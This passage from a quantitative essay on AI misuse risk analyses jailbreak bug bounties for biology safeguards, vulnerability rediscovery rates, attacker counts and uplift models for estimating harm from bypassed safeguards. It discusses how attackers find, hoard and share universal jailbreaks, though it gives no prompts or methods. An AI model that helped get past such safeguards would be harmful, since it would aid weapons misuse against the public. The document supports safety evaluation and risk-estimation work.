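The rediscovery rate was higher in stable releases than in development releases for Chromium, but lower for Firefox. However, Chromium's stable releases had more than six times as many outside reporters as its development releases, and their vulnerabilities stayed open more than six times as long. After dividing by the number of reporters and the number of days vulnerabilities stayed open, the rate is about 20 times higher in development releases than in stable ones for Chromium, and about 1.4 times higher for Firefox.

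This division is crude because it ignores internal teams and treats every day alike, but its result agrees with Atefi and colleagues' conclusion that vulnerabilities are harder to find in stable releases. Testing during development has already removed many of the easy ones. A rediscovery rate measured on an early prototype of a model's safeguards would likewise be a poor guide to the rate after several rounds of repairs.

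Rediscoveries also cluster soon after the initial report. For an unfixed Chromium vulnerability, the fitted chance of rediscovery falls from about 1% on the first day after that report to 0.2% on the tenth and 0.04% on the hundredth. Atefi and colleagues infer that people find a limited pool of vulnerabilities quickly, while others may stay hidden for a long time. If jailbreaks behave the same way, leaving one unfixed is most dangerous in the days just after a tester reports it. A jailbreak that nobody else reports for months is probably hard to find, though it could still be easy for someone with the right skill.

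Another possible explanation is that hunters save up bugs they find in development releases and report them once they reach a stable release, where they might pay more. Atefi and colleagues found no higher reward for stable-release bugs in either browser's policy.

Outsiders and internal teams found different bugs. Internal Chromium reports were most often about memory buffer errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it. Outsiders most often reported programs using memory they had already released. In both browsers, the two groups' reports differed significantly in severity, type, release, affected component and programming language. With thousands of reports, even small differences are statistically significant, but these results support opening a search to outsiders.

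There is much less evidence on attackers. Atefi and colleagues identified only 37 Chromium and 18 Firefox vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited, and they caution that results from so few may not generalise. All 37 in Chromium affected stable releases, compared with 79% of outside reports. In Firefox, 63% of the exploited vulnerabilities were critical, compared with 26% of outside reports. XPConnect, the Firefox component that attackers exploited most often, was rare among outside reports. However, memory buffer errors, the type that attackers used most in both browsers, were also among the two types that outsiders reported most.

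Atefi and colleagues suggest that bounties should steer hunters towards the kinds of flaws attackers exploit. But the differences between the flaws hunters report and those attackers exploit don't prove that hunters search in the wrong places, because attackers choose which of the flaws they find to use. They can't use a flaw that exists only in a development release against ordinary users, for example. A list of exploited flaws would therefore over-represent severe flaws and those in stable releases, even if attackers and hunters had found the same ones. The list also leaves out attacks that nobody noticed.

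### Rediscovery depends on who is searching

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) gives the most cited estimate of rediscovery. Of 2,679 vulnerabilities in four software projects, nearly all of high or critical severity, 340 (12.7%) had at least one duplicate report from a different party. The rate was 3.5% for the encryption library OpenSSL, 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android.

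These are the revised figures. In the first version, some of the Chrome "duplicates" came from Google's automated testing system finding the same bug twice, or from one person filing two reports. Correcting the data for the two browsers lowered each browser's rate by about three percentage points. A bounty for jailbreaks would have the same problem if it counted two reports from one automated attack as independent finds.

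Even a carefully checked rediscovery rate can be too low. People have little reason to report a bug after a patch is public, so the count mostly covers the weeks before the patch. Records can also omit rediscoveries. Two groups independently found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but the project credited only one. And people who find a vulnerability in order to exploit it will not report it.

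Some errors also go in the other direction. Hunters sometimes submit the same bug repeatedly under different aliases. They also follow each other's public work, so two finds in the same part of a program may not be independent.

Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied a different pair of populations in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation report. A private group that they call BUSBY gave them data on more than 200 exploits (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability). They measured how often outsiders found and disclosed vulnerabilities that the group had kept secret. The table compares their results with the others.

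| Source | Who found the vulnerability first | Who found it again | Period | Share found again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herr and colleagues | Anyone who reported it to the vendor | A second party who reported it | Mostly until a patch appeared | 12.7% |
| Atefi and colleagues, Chromium stable | Hunters or internal teams | A different hunter or team | Not fixed | 8.6% |
| Ablon and Bogart | A private group that kept it secret | Anyone who made it public | One year | 5.76% (median) |
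| Ablon and Bogart | A private group that kept it secret | Anyone who made it public | 90 days | 0.87% (median) |

Some of the gap comes from how the rate was calculated. The 5.76% is a median over one-year periods, and its denominator includes exploits whose status Ablon and Bogart could not determine. Their survival analysis of 127 of the exploits gave an average life of 6.9 years before public discovery. If the discovery rate is constant, as their model assumes, that means about 13% a year, more than twice the median.

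The estimates still differ over short periods. The same constant rate implies that outsiders find about 3.5% of the private group's vulnerabilities within 90 days, whereas Herr and colleagues found that second parties had reported 9.5% of Chrome vulnerabilities and 20.2% of Android vulnerabilities within three months.

Ablon and Bogart suggest that private groups look for different vulnerabilities than public finders do and use different techniques. Many public finders use automated testing, which often finds different bugs than a person does by studying the code. The few exploits the group bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average.

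A simple model shows how much the choice of populations matters. Let s_i be the chance that a group of specialists finds bug i, and h_i the chance that a team of hunters does, with the two searching independently. The share of the specialists' finds that the hunters also find is then, on average, about

Σ s_i h_i / Σ s_i

The share of attackers' bugs that hunters also find is high when both groups are good at finding the same bugs and low when their strengths differ. For example, a program might have 20 shallow bugs and 80 deep ones. The hunters have a 50% chance of finding each shallow bug and a 1% chance of finding each deep one, while specialist attackers have a 10% chance of finding each bug of either kind. A second, equally good team of hunters would find about 46% of what the first team found, but about 11% of what the specialists found. If the developer fixed everything the first team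 reported, the specialists would still have nearly 90% of the bugs they found.

Hunters can therefore often find the same bugs as one another and still miss most of the bugs attackers would find. Estimates based on duplicate reports have the same weakness when all the duplicates come from one kind of tester. To estimate residual misuse risk, a developer needs to know how much of what attackers would find its testers have already found. Ablon and Bogart's study comes closest to measuring this for software. It starts with vulnerabilities found by a skilled private group and measures how many the rest of the world also discovered. In any given year, most of them were not discovered by anyone else.

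Those results don't apply directly to jailbreaks. Ablon and Bogart found that some vulnerabilities disappear when a developer rewrites the surrounding code without noticing the flaw. AI developers retrain classifiers and replace models far more often than browser makers rewrite old code, so a secret jailbreak is unlikely to last 6.9 years. However, an attacker may need a jailbreak to work for only a few weeks.

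A developer could measure coverage directly by hiring specialists who haven't seen the bounty reports and checking how many of their jailbreaks the hunters had already submitted. The sample would be small. If the hunters had submitted one of the specialists' ten jailbreaks, the estimated coverage would be 10%, with a 95% interval from 0.3% to 45%. The estimate would also apply only to attackers who search the way those specialists do.

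### The biology bounties of OpenAI and Anthropic

Jailbreak bounties restrict who may search much more than ordinary software bounties do. OpenAI's began in July 2025 with the *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), a ten-level challenge on biological and chemical risks for its ChatGPT agent. A version for GPT-5 followed within months. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened in April 2026, required hunters to find one prompt that got answers to all five biosafety questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. It covered only the desktop version of the coding tool Codex.

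OpenAI invited a vetted list of biology red-teamers and reviewed applications from others. A non-disclosure agreement covered every prompt, reply, finding and message. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to answer all five questions and could give smaller awards for partial success.

On 9 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned this into a permanent private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. The reward applied to both GPT-5.5 and the newer GPT-5.6, though testing of GPT-5.5 was to end on 27 July. Applicants must already have a ChatGPT account and give their name, affiliation and experience. Those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI runs a separate public Safety Bug Bounty for other kinds of abuse and safety risk.

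Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) is a standing programme with similar restrictions. As of March 2026, it paid up to $35,000 for each novel universal jailbreak that drew detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions, depending on how detailed and accurate the answers were. Accepted hunters get free access to a version of Anthropic's most advanced model with its current classifiers. They may say publicly that they take part, but need permission to describe a jailbreak, even one Anthropic has already fixed.

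These rules are reasonable, because an open contest on weapons questions would give potential attackers practice and a published jailbreak would help them immediately. But the rules also select an unusual group. People who have no affiliation or don't want to give a name may never apply. Maillart and colleagues describe reputation as an important motive for hunters, so those who can't publish their findings have less to gain. A vetted group may know more biology than most attackers but lack the habits of anonymous hobbyists who spend their free time trying to get past a model's refusals.

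The tasks also exclude some approaches that an attacker could take. A hunter who needed a different prompt for each of the five questions would not have qualified for OpenAI's main reward, but an attacker can use several prompts as long as the total effort is bearable. OpenAI's earlier *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) had ten questions and offered $10,000 to the first team to answer them all with several prompts. An attacker also doesn't have to use Codex if another product with the same model is easier to break. Because the number of questions fell from ten to five between the two rounds, a success in one would not mean the same as a success in the other.

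OpenAI's July announcement and Anthropic's programme page state the rewards and rules but not the number of applicants, active hunters, hours or successful claims. Anthropic has published such figures for some earlier rounds, including the 183 active testers in the first Constitutional Classifiers programme. These figures matter even when nobody succeeds, because a thousand failed searches are much stronger evidence than ten. Both developers could publish them, along with the number of duplicate reports, without revealing a jailbreak.

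### What an unclaimed reward shows

The size of the reward is public even when the results are not, and it is tempting to treat it as a measurement. If a developer offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak and nobody claims it, a jailbreak must cost more than $50,000 to find, or somebody would have taken the money. Maillart and colleagues trace the idea that competitive rewards can reveal how secure an organisation is to the computer scientist Stuart Schechter. Andy Ozment built on his work and proposed an auction in which the reward starts low and rises steadily until somebody reports a bug:

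R(t) = R₀ + εt

Here R₀ is the starting reward and ε is the amount added per unit of time. Only the first hunter to report the bug is paid, so waiting for a higher reward risks losing it to a rival. The reward claimed is therefore a rough estimate of what the bug cost to find. Maillart and colleagues point out that R₀ and ε are hard to set because the organiser doesn't know how much work a bug takes or how many hunters are competing.

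A claimed reward is fairly good evidence, since at least one person found the search worthwhile for that amount. The lack of a claim is much weaker evidence, because hunters must decide whether to search before they know whether they will succeed.

Suppose ten equally good hunters each have a 10% chance of finding a universal jailbreak in 16 hours, and each values an hour of work at $100. If only the first to succeed receives $25,000, as in OpenAI's April terms, each has about a 6.5% chance of collecting it. Their expected reward is just over $1,600, barely more than the cost of their time. If all ten search, there is a 35% chance that none succeeds and the reward goes unclaimed, even though the average cost of a success is only about $16,000. If the hunters decide the expected profit is too small and don't search, the reward will go unclaimed whatever a jailbreak costs.

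The length of the test also matters. For Anthropic's February 2025 demonstration, HackerOne lists prizes of $10,000 for clearing all eight levels with several jailbreaks and $20,000 for clearing them with a single one. Both prizes were still unclaimed two days before four teams succeeded.

The inference also assumes that everyone able to break the model knows about the reward and is allowed to compete for it. The price doesn't reflect a biologist who has never heard of bug bounties, an expert whose application the developer rejects, or one whose employer forbids side work. For instance, the experts who found universal jailbreaks in Anthropic's two-stage cascade were working outside its bounty programme.

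People who know about the reward may have better offers. Herr and colleagues write that malicious buyers will almost always pay more for a vulnerability than the software's maker will, sometimes far more, and that the broker Zerodium has advertised bounties of several million dollars. Ablon and Bogart mention reports that the FBI paid about $1 million for a technique to unlock a single iPhone. They conclude that the price of such an exploit mostly reflects its value and scarcity rather than the labour of finding it. Buyers may therefore be willing to pay far more for a break than it costs to find. Even a legal alternative can draw hunters away, as the launch of new programmes did on HackerOne.

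Changes in the reward are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's top offer rose from $15,000 in an early bounty on its classifiers to $25,000 in a later one on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and then to $35,000. The reward may have risen because stronger safeguards made the work harder, but a developer might also offer more because a jailbreak has become more dangerous or because too few people applied. OpenAI doubled its reward without giving a reason in its announcement.

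Attackers who don't report what they find distort the evidence from a bug bounty most. Someone who wants to use a universal jailbreak loses it by reporting it, because the developer will fix the flaw. They would accept a $50,000 reward only if the jailbreak were worth less than that to them, and a group planning a mass killing may not accept any amount. The reward can therefore go unclaimed for a year while an attacker uses a jailbreak that would have qualified for it.

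## How can risk be calculated when the number of attackers is unknown?

The chance that at least one attacker finds a bypass is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where N is the number of attackers. Test results, including an unclaimed bounty, don't show how many people want to misuse a model. A developer that doesn't know N can list its plausible values, give each a probability, apply the formula to each, and average the results, weighted by probability. Averaging the values of N before applying the formula can give a very different answer.

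### Averaging over the possible numbers

Suppose each attacker has a 1% chance of finding a bypass, and the developer considers 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attackers equally likely.

| Attackers (N) | Probability of this number | Chance of at least one success | Expected number of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 1% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 25% | 9.6% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 25% | 63% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 25% | almost 100% | 10 |
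| Average | | 43% | 2.8 |

The chance of at least one success is 43%. The formula would give 94% if the developer used the arithmetic mean of N (about 278) and 27% if the developer used the geometric mean (about 32).

The arithmetic mean gives too high a chance because each additional attacker raises the chance by less than the one before. Going from 100 attackers to 1,000 raises it by only 37 percentage points. By Jensen's inequality, the arithmetic mean never understates the chance when the curve flattens in this way. The geometric mean can overstate or understate it.

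The expected number of successes is the arithmetic mean of N times p, which here is 2.8. A developer therefore needs only the mean if the concern is harm that adds up across cases, but needs the whole distribution of N if the concern is a single catastrophe. The mean depends heavily on the largest values of N. If the developer lowers the probability of 1,000 attackers from 25% to 5% and divides the remaining 95% equally among the other three values, the expected number of successes falls from 2.8 to 0.85. The chance of at least one success falls less steeply, from 43% to 28%.

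For rare crimes, the list of possible numbers of attackers should include zero. If there is a 50% chance that nobody tries to misuse a model for a biological attack in a given year, the chance of a successful attack that year can't exceed 50%, however weak the safeguards are.

A standard alternative to a list is to assume that attackers turn up independently of one another at an average rate of λ per year. N then follows a Poisson distribution, and the averaging gives

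chance of at least one success = 1 − exp(−λp)

Suppose the number of attackers follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ, and each attacker independently succeeds with probability p. Successes then average λp, and the chance that there are none is exp(−λp). With an average of 50 attackers and p = 1%, the chance of at least one success is 39%, almost the same as for exactly 50 attackers.

The two results are close because a Poisson distribution adds little uncertainty. If the average is 50, the actual number is between 36 and 64 in about 95% of years. This describes chance variation around a known average, but the developer doesn't know the average. One way to represent that ignorance is to give λ a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities, with mean μ and shape k. The formula becomes

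chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 + μp/k)^(−k)

A smaller k means more uncertainty about λ. With a mean of 50 attackers a year and p = 1%, the chance of at least one success in a year falls from 39% when λ is known to 33% when k is 1 and 16% when k is 0.1. When k is 0.1, there is a better than even chance that attackers arrive at a rate of less than one a year, and about a 7% chance that the rate is above 200 a year. The expected number of successes is 0.5 a year in all three cases.

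### When attackers succeed or fail together

The calculations so far assume that attackers succeed or fail independently. But attackers who use the same model face the same flaws. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the safeguards contain a flaw that gives each of 50 attackers a 10% chance of success, and that nobody can succeed without it. Each attacker's overall chance is still 1%, but the chance of at least one success is only about 10%, because there is a 90% chance that the flaw doesn't exist. If it does exist, an average of five attackers succeed.

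Sharing bypasses increases the expected number of successful attackers without changing the chance that at least one succeeds. Suppose 50 attackers search independently, each with a 1% chance of finding a bypass. If anyone who finds one posts it and all the others use it, the chance of at least one success is still 39%, but the expected number of successful attackers rises from 0.5 to about 20.

| How the 50 attackers are connected | Chance of at least one success | Expected number of successes | Chance of five or more successes |
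|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, 1% each | 39% | 0.5 | 0.015% |
| 10% chance of a shared flaw | 10% | 0.5 | 5.7% |
| Independent search, but the first finder posts the bypass | 39% | 20 | 39% |

A shared flaw is thus less dangerous than independent attackers if one success is enough to cause a disaster. It is more dangerous if society could cope with one successful attack but not five, because it makes five or more successes nearly 400 times as likely.

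Testing is also better at detecting a shared flaw than at ruling out one unusually skilled attacker. If the developer initially puts the probability of a shared flaw at 10%, and 50 testers who would each have a 10% chance of exploiting it all fail, the developer can lower that probability to about 0.06%. This holds only if testers can find the flaw as easily as attackers can, and if the flaw was present during testing. A later update to the model could introduce a new one.

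The number of attackers and their chance of success may also rise together, for example because news of a jailbreak attracts new attackers. Suppose half of all years are quiet, with 10 attackers who each have a 0.1% chance of success, and half are busy, with 100 attackers who each have a 1.9% chance. A developer that estimates N and p separately would multiply the average number of attackers, 55, by the average chance, 1%, and expect 0.55 successes per year, when the true average is 0.96.

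### The uplift model

A single value of p also hides how long attackers are willing to keep trying. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues takes account of this in its uplift model, which estimates how much yearly harm an AI assistant adds to the harm that would occur without it. The AI Security Institute describes the model as the critical link between how well safeguards perform and overall risk. Its inputs are:

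- a, the expected number of misuse attempts per year
- D, the expected damage per successful attempt
- f_T(t), the distribution of the time that attackers invest before they stop
- p_none(t) and p_pre(t), the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds with no assistant and with an assistant that has no safeguards
- Q, the number of harmful requests that an attacker makes per unit of time to an assistant without safeguards
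- E(r), the extra time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests

Adversarial testing provides only E(r). Experts estimate the other inputs, using tests of the model's dangerous capabilities for p_pre and Q.

The expected yearly harm in each situation is

R = aD ∫ p(t) f_T(t) dt

The integral is the average chance of success across attackers who stop at different times. The uplift is the harm with the safeguarded assistant minus the harm with no assistant:

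U = R_post − R_none

The test results enter through the success curve for the safeguarded assistant, p_post:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Without safeguards, an attacker who needs r answers gets them in time r/Q. With safeguards, the same answers take E(r) longer, so the attacker reaches the same chance of success later and the success curve shifts to the right. Impatient attackers give up before their chance of success rises much.

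Suppose there are ten attempts a year and each success causes $100 million of damage. Eight of the ten attackers stop after 5 weeks and the other two after 20 weeks. Each week of work adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of success without an assistant, or 1 percentage point with one that has no safeguards. Getting past the safeguards takes 10 weeks, after which the attacker has a universal jailbreak and loses no more time to them.

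| Situation | Chance of success, 5-week attacker | Chance of success, 20-week attacker | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.5% | 2% | $8 million |
| Assistant without safeguards | 5% | 20% | $80 million |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0% | 10% | $20 million |

The safeguards cut the uplift from $72 million a year to $12 million. All of the $20 million comes from the two persistent attackers, who have 10 weeks left after evading the safeguards. The risk model gives expected harm, so a developer worried about any attacker succeeding has to calculate the chance of at least one success separately. That chance is 19% if the two attackers succeed or fail independently.

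Equation 2 of the paper, which gives the risk with no assistant, appears to contain a misprint. It uses p_pre where the definitions imply p_none, a curve the paper defines but never uses in an equation. In this example, a reader who used the printed equation would subtract $80 million instead of $8 million and conclude that releasing the safeguarded assistant prevents $60 million of harm a year.

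The equation that shifts the curve can also understate the risk, because it assumes that attackers keep trying to evade the safeguards until they abandon the attack. In the example, this gives the 5-week attackers no chance of success with the safeguarded assistant, although they would have a 0.5% chance with no assistant. If nobody could get past the safeguards, the uplift would be minus $8 million, as if the assistant protected the public by wasting attackers' time. Some attackers may waste their time this way, but others will give up on the assistant and continue without it. A cautious developer could use the no-assistant curve wherever it is higher, which raises the expected harm with safeguards to $24 million and the uplift to $16 million.

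### Can false assumptions be made conservative?

The model makes six assumptions, including that the number of attempts per year is fixed, that attempts are spread evenly over time, and that each attempt is independent of the others. Some of the assumptions are false, but Clymer and colleagues think a developer can choose each one so that any error overstates the risk. This works better for some assumptions than for others.

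Conservative assumptions work well for the requests that attackers make. The risk model assumes that attackers would make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards, which is unlikely, since people who meet a refusal usually try something else. To compensate, the safety case lets testers pick the easiest requests and answer them in any order. A real weapons project needs particular answers in a particular order, so the testers have the easier task. The developer also uses an upper bound for the number of useful requests per day.

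The yearly number of attempts is harder to make conservative. It can vary, because expected harm depends only on its average. But the formula uses the same number with and without the assistant, and an assistant that makes weapons seem achievable could persuade more people to try. Suppose it raises the number of attempts in the example from 10 to 20. Expected harm with the safeguarded assistant becomes $48 million, while harm with no assistant stays at $8 million, so the true uplift is $40 million. Entering 20 attempts in both parts of the formula gives only $32 million, and the developer would have to enter 25 to get the right answer. A high enough number is always conservative, but the developer can't know how high that is without estimating how many more people the assistant would persuade to try.

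Whether it is conservative to assume that attempts succeed independently depends on which risk the developer wants to limit. The assumption doesn't change the estimate of expected harm as long as each attempt's chance of success is right. If the real danger is a shared flaw, the assumption overstates the chance of at least one success (39% instead of 10% in the earlier example) but greatly understates the chance of five or more.

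The claim that testers are more competent on average than attackers supports conclusions about a typical attacker better than conclusions about the fastest of many. The hypothetical developer hires contractors for their skill at evading safeguards, gives them no shares in the company and drops those who do much worse than the rest. A typical novice would probably take longer than such a tester to get past the safeguards, but a large group of novices may include someone faster.

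Suppose ten testers take an average of 10 weeks to find a universal jailbreak, while 100 attackers are half as good and take an average of 20 weeks. If the times follow an exponential distribution, the fastest tester takes one week on average and the fastest attacker takes a fifth of a week, because there are more attackers. This has little effect on the estimate if the fastest attacker works alone. But if that attacker posts the jailbreak, everyone's evasion time falls to almost zero, and the uplift in the example rises to $72 million.

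Clymer and colleagues anticipate that attackers will share jailbreaks. They have testers keep testing after release and look for jailbreaks on social media and black markets, and they simulate what happens if safeguards suddenly fail. These measures limit how long a shared jailbreak stays useful, but they don't make attackers' attempts independent of each other.

The effects of conservative choices also multiply, so doubling each of the number of attempts, the damage per success and the chance of success makes the estimated uplift eight times as large. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies needlessly. They call their model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, but they think it is generally more helpful than no model. Their safety case relies only on expert judgement to show that its assumptions and inputs are conservative,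 so its conclusion is no more reliable than the experts' estimates.

### Counting attackers in cybercrime

Cybercrime offers the best evidence for such estimates because attacks are common and many victims report them, but the records are still incomplete. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the $16.6 billion of losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2024 with an estimate of about $500 billion a year for cybercrime worldwide. This thirtyfold gap exists partly because the FBI is a single American agency, but the paper also treats reported losses as only a lower bound.

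AI developers also have records of misuse. Anthropic, for example, classified 13,873 actions by people who misused its models into 482 attack techniques, and gave each person a risk score from 0 to 100. Such records leave out undetected attackers, so a developer that catches 50 attackers in a year could have faced about 56 if it detects 90% of them, or 500 if it detects 10%.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine risk models that each multiply the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage. The most detailed example covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies before AI made a difference. Each attacker is a group of about ten criminals who use ransomware supplied by a larger gang. No register of such groups exists, so Murray and colleagues started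 with an estimate of the total number of ransomware gang affiliates and narrowed it down.

| Step | Low estimate | Most likely | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliates of ransomware gangs | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| Share that are groups of about ten | 10% | about a third, rounded to 200 groups | 50% |
| Share that attack companies of this size | 25% | 40% | 50% |
| Share that both encrypt and steal data | 20% | 40% | 70% |
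| Share that break in through a software vulnerability | 32% | 29% | 32% |
| Resulting number of groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |

They treat 1 and 40 groups as the 5th and 95th percentiles. If each group needed a bypass and had a 1% chance of finding one, the chance that at least one group succeeded would be 1% with the low estimate, 10% with the most likely estimate and 33% with the high estimate.

The range leaves out some of the uncertainty. The starting figure of 700 comes from assuming that three large gangs have 150 affiliates each and five others have 50 each, although Murray and colleagues put the number of active gangs at about 80. The low and high estimates use different values for three of the shares but the same figure of 700. On the other hand, the three shares are unlikely to all be at their low values or all at their high values.

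The number of attempts per group is just as uncertain. Murray and colleagues estimated it in three ways:

- A group of ten has enough staff for about 150 attempts a year.
- Records suggest three to four successful attacks per person per year. If one attempt in ten succeeds, a group makes about 350.
- A group that wants one ransom a month needs about 400, because only 10% of attempts succeed and only 30% of successful attacks lead to a payment.

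Their final estimate was 200, with a range from 75 to 500. Multiplying the low figures for groups and attempts gives 75 attacks a year, and multiplying the high ones gives 20,000.

How an attempt is defined matters even more than these ranges suggest. One source reports 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, which would be about 160,000 each if there were 3,000 criminals. Murray and colleagues found this implausible and suspected that such counts include every phishing email or automated scan. A count of misuse attempts on an AI model could be inflated in the same way if it included everyone who typed a harmful request out of curiosity.

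The estimate of 350 attempts comes from dividing recorded successes by an assumed chance of success. If that chance is too high, the estimated number of attempts is too low, and the errors cancel when the model multiplies the two. So the number of successful ransomware attacks can be fairly well known even when the number of attempts and the success rate are not. The errors can't be cancelled this way for a catastrophe that has never happened, because there are no recorded successes to divide.

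### How much experts disagree

To estimate how AI changes these numbers, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom took part. The experts made estimates for the ransomware scenario, discussed them and then estimated again. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no upper limit. One expert gave a figure for an AI-assisted attack that was a third of the figure without AI.

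For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used language models prompted to play different kinds of security expert. On the ransomware scenario, the models' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The number of attackers is one of those quantities, so the models are least reliable for the input where a substitute for experts would be most useful.

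The combined estimates come from repeated random draws. For each draw, the computer picks one expert and takes every input from that expert's distributions, so if an expert expects both more attackers and more skilled ones, those estimates are used together. This extends the averaging over N in the simple example to all the inputs.

In a sensitivity analysis of all nine scenarios, the four factors contributed similarly to the uncertainty in total harm, so learning the exact number of attackers would remove only part of that uncertainty. No factor consistently explained most of the increase in risk from AI, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the main factor. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

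Their models also assume that attackers have full access to the AI's capabilities, and so leave out the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards, which adversarial testing measures. They suggest multiplying the result by this chance, but omitted the step because current AI models can still be jailbroken. Participants in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) likewise estimated an attacker's chance of success assuming that the attacker already had access. Anterola and colleagues include a multiplier for how a developer releases its model, but they chose its values themselves and say that a real audit would need measurements, including jailbreak success rates.

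Anterola and colleagues didn't measure the number of attacks either. They chose baseline figures for ten types of attack so that the total harm matched the $500 billion estimate. That estimate has a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so their results could be five times too high or half the true value. They estimate that the most advanced models, released to the public as of June 2026, would add about $68 billion of harm a year. Even at the bottom of the interval, the added harm would be far above their $1 billion reference level. The $68 billion figure leaves out the benefits of AI for defenders and depends on their other assumptions.

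They add that the number of attacks may stop depending on the number of attackers. If AI agents can carry out whole attacks by themselves, one person could launch as many as the available computing power allows.

### Counting attackers in biological and chemical misuse

For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues use the same formula but give no value for the number of attempts, because they consider the evidence too thin. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also notes a lack of reliable risk estimates for such events. Murray and colleagues describe the underlying difficulty for new types of cyberattack that nobody has yet attempted, where the historical number of attackers is zero and multiplying it by any increase from AI still gives zero. Whoever makes the estimate therefore has to choose a starting number without data.

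In *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring*, Kim and Potluri (2025) assume 30 attempts a year, the number of mass-murder incidents in the United States in 2017, which they took from an FBI report on active shooters. They multiply this by their estimate of the average casualties an attacker would cause by following an AI model's instructions for a biological or chemical weapon. For sarin, a nerve agent, they estimate about 19 casualties per attempt, or 568 per year.

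Most people who commit shootings would probably never spend months on a chemical weapon, so 30 attempts a year may be far too high for the United States. That figure also excludes every other country. Kim and Potluri's table lists five major sarin attacks since 1975, or about one a decade. At that rate, the same calculation gives about two casualties a year instead of 568. But a list of major attacks leaves out failed attempts, so one a decade is too low as an attempt rate. Kim and Potluri recommend treating their scores as order-of-magnitude estimates, but the two rates differ by a factor of 300.

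A developer can instead work out how many attackers it would take to make the risk unacceptable:

largest acceptable N = ln(1 − acceptable chance) / ln(1 − p)

If the developer accepts a 5% chance that at least one attacker finds a bypass, it can tolerate at most 5 attackers when p is 1% and 51 when p is 0.1%. Experts may find it easier to judge whether there could be more than five serious attempts in a year than to estimate the most likely number.

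The answer may still depend on which record of attacker numbers evaluators trust. If each attacker has a 1% chance of a bypass, the Poisson formula gives a 26% chance of at least one bypass in a year with 30 attackers a year, but 0.1% with one attacker a decade. The choice of record would matter much less if each attacker's chance were 0.01%, since even 30 attackers a year would then have only a 0.3% chance of at least one bypass. But by the rule of three, about 30,000 testers would have to try and fail to show that the chance is that low.

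## When does the assumption of a fixed attacker population fail?

All the estimates so far apply a test result to a later period of use, so they rely on little changing in between. The assumption of a fixed population has four parts: attackers come from the same pool as the testers, have the same abilities, face the same target, and search independently of one another. If attackers join, leave or change during the period, the population is open.

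| Claim | Estimates that depend on it | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Same people | The upper limit for N attackers after n testers fail; the uplift model's fixed number of attempts per year | New searchers arrive after release |
| Same abilities | Success rates per query or per hour; the unseen probability | Attackers study the defence; software multiplies one person's effort |
| Same target | All of them | Patches, model updates and new tools |
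| Independent searches | The chance that at least one of N attackers succeeds; capture-recapture; any count of testers as separate trials | People share bypasses; AI searchers repeat one another |

### Bypasses that other people find

An attacker doesn't have to find a bypass if somebody else publishes one. Take ten people who want to misuse a model, each with a 0.05% chance of finding a bypass within a year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 0.5%. Now add 10,000 curious users who mean no harm but have the same 0.05% chance, and let a fifth of those who find a bypass publish it. On average, five users find one and one of the five publishes. The chance that a public bypass appears is

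1 − (1 − 0.0005 × 0.2)^10,000 ≈ 63%

The table gives the chance that at least one attacker gets a bypass, whether by searching or by reading about it.

| Curious users | 10 attackers | 100 attackers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 65% |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

If only attackers are searching for a bypass, going from 10 attackers to 100 makes a bypass almost ten times as likely. If 10,000 curious users are also searching, the same increase adds less than two percentage points to the probability. The number of attackers then hardly affects whether they have a bypass, but it still affects the damage, because all of them can use a published one. With 10 attackers and 10,000 curious users, an average of 6.3 attackers get a bypass, compared with 0.005 if the attackers search alone.

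Even an excellent test result wouldn't rule out a public bypass. By the rule of three, about 6,000 testers would all have to fail before a developer could claim that p is at most 0.05%, and at that value a public bypass is still more likely than not.

Clymer and colleagues write that safeguards can become less effective after release because many more people can look for ways around them, and that people who don't intend to misuse the model themselves may find and share universal jailbreaks.

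The example may exaggerate the danger in the case of weapons misuse. A hobbyist who wants a model to write something rude has no reason to defeat the classifiers that guard biology questions, and a trick that produces rude text may not get past them. Davies found that his team needed far longer to jailbreak the same model for biological requests than for other harmful ones. The share of finders who publish is also invented, and a bounty gives them a reason to report a bypass instead.

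### How public jailbreaks spread and how long they last

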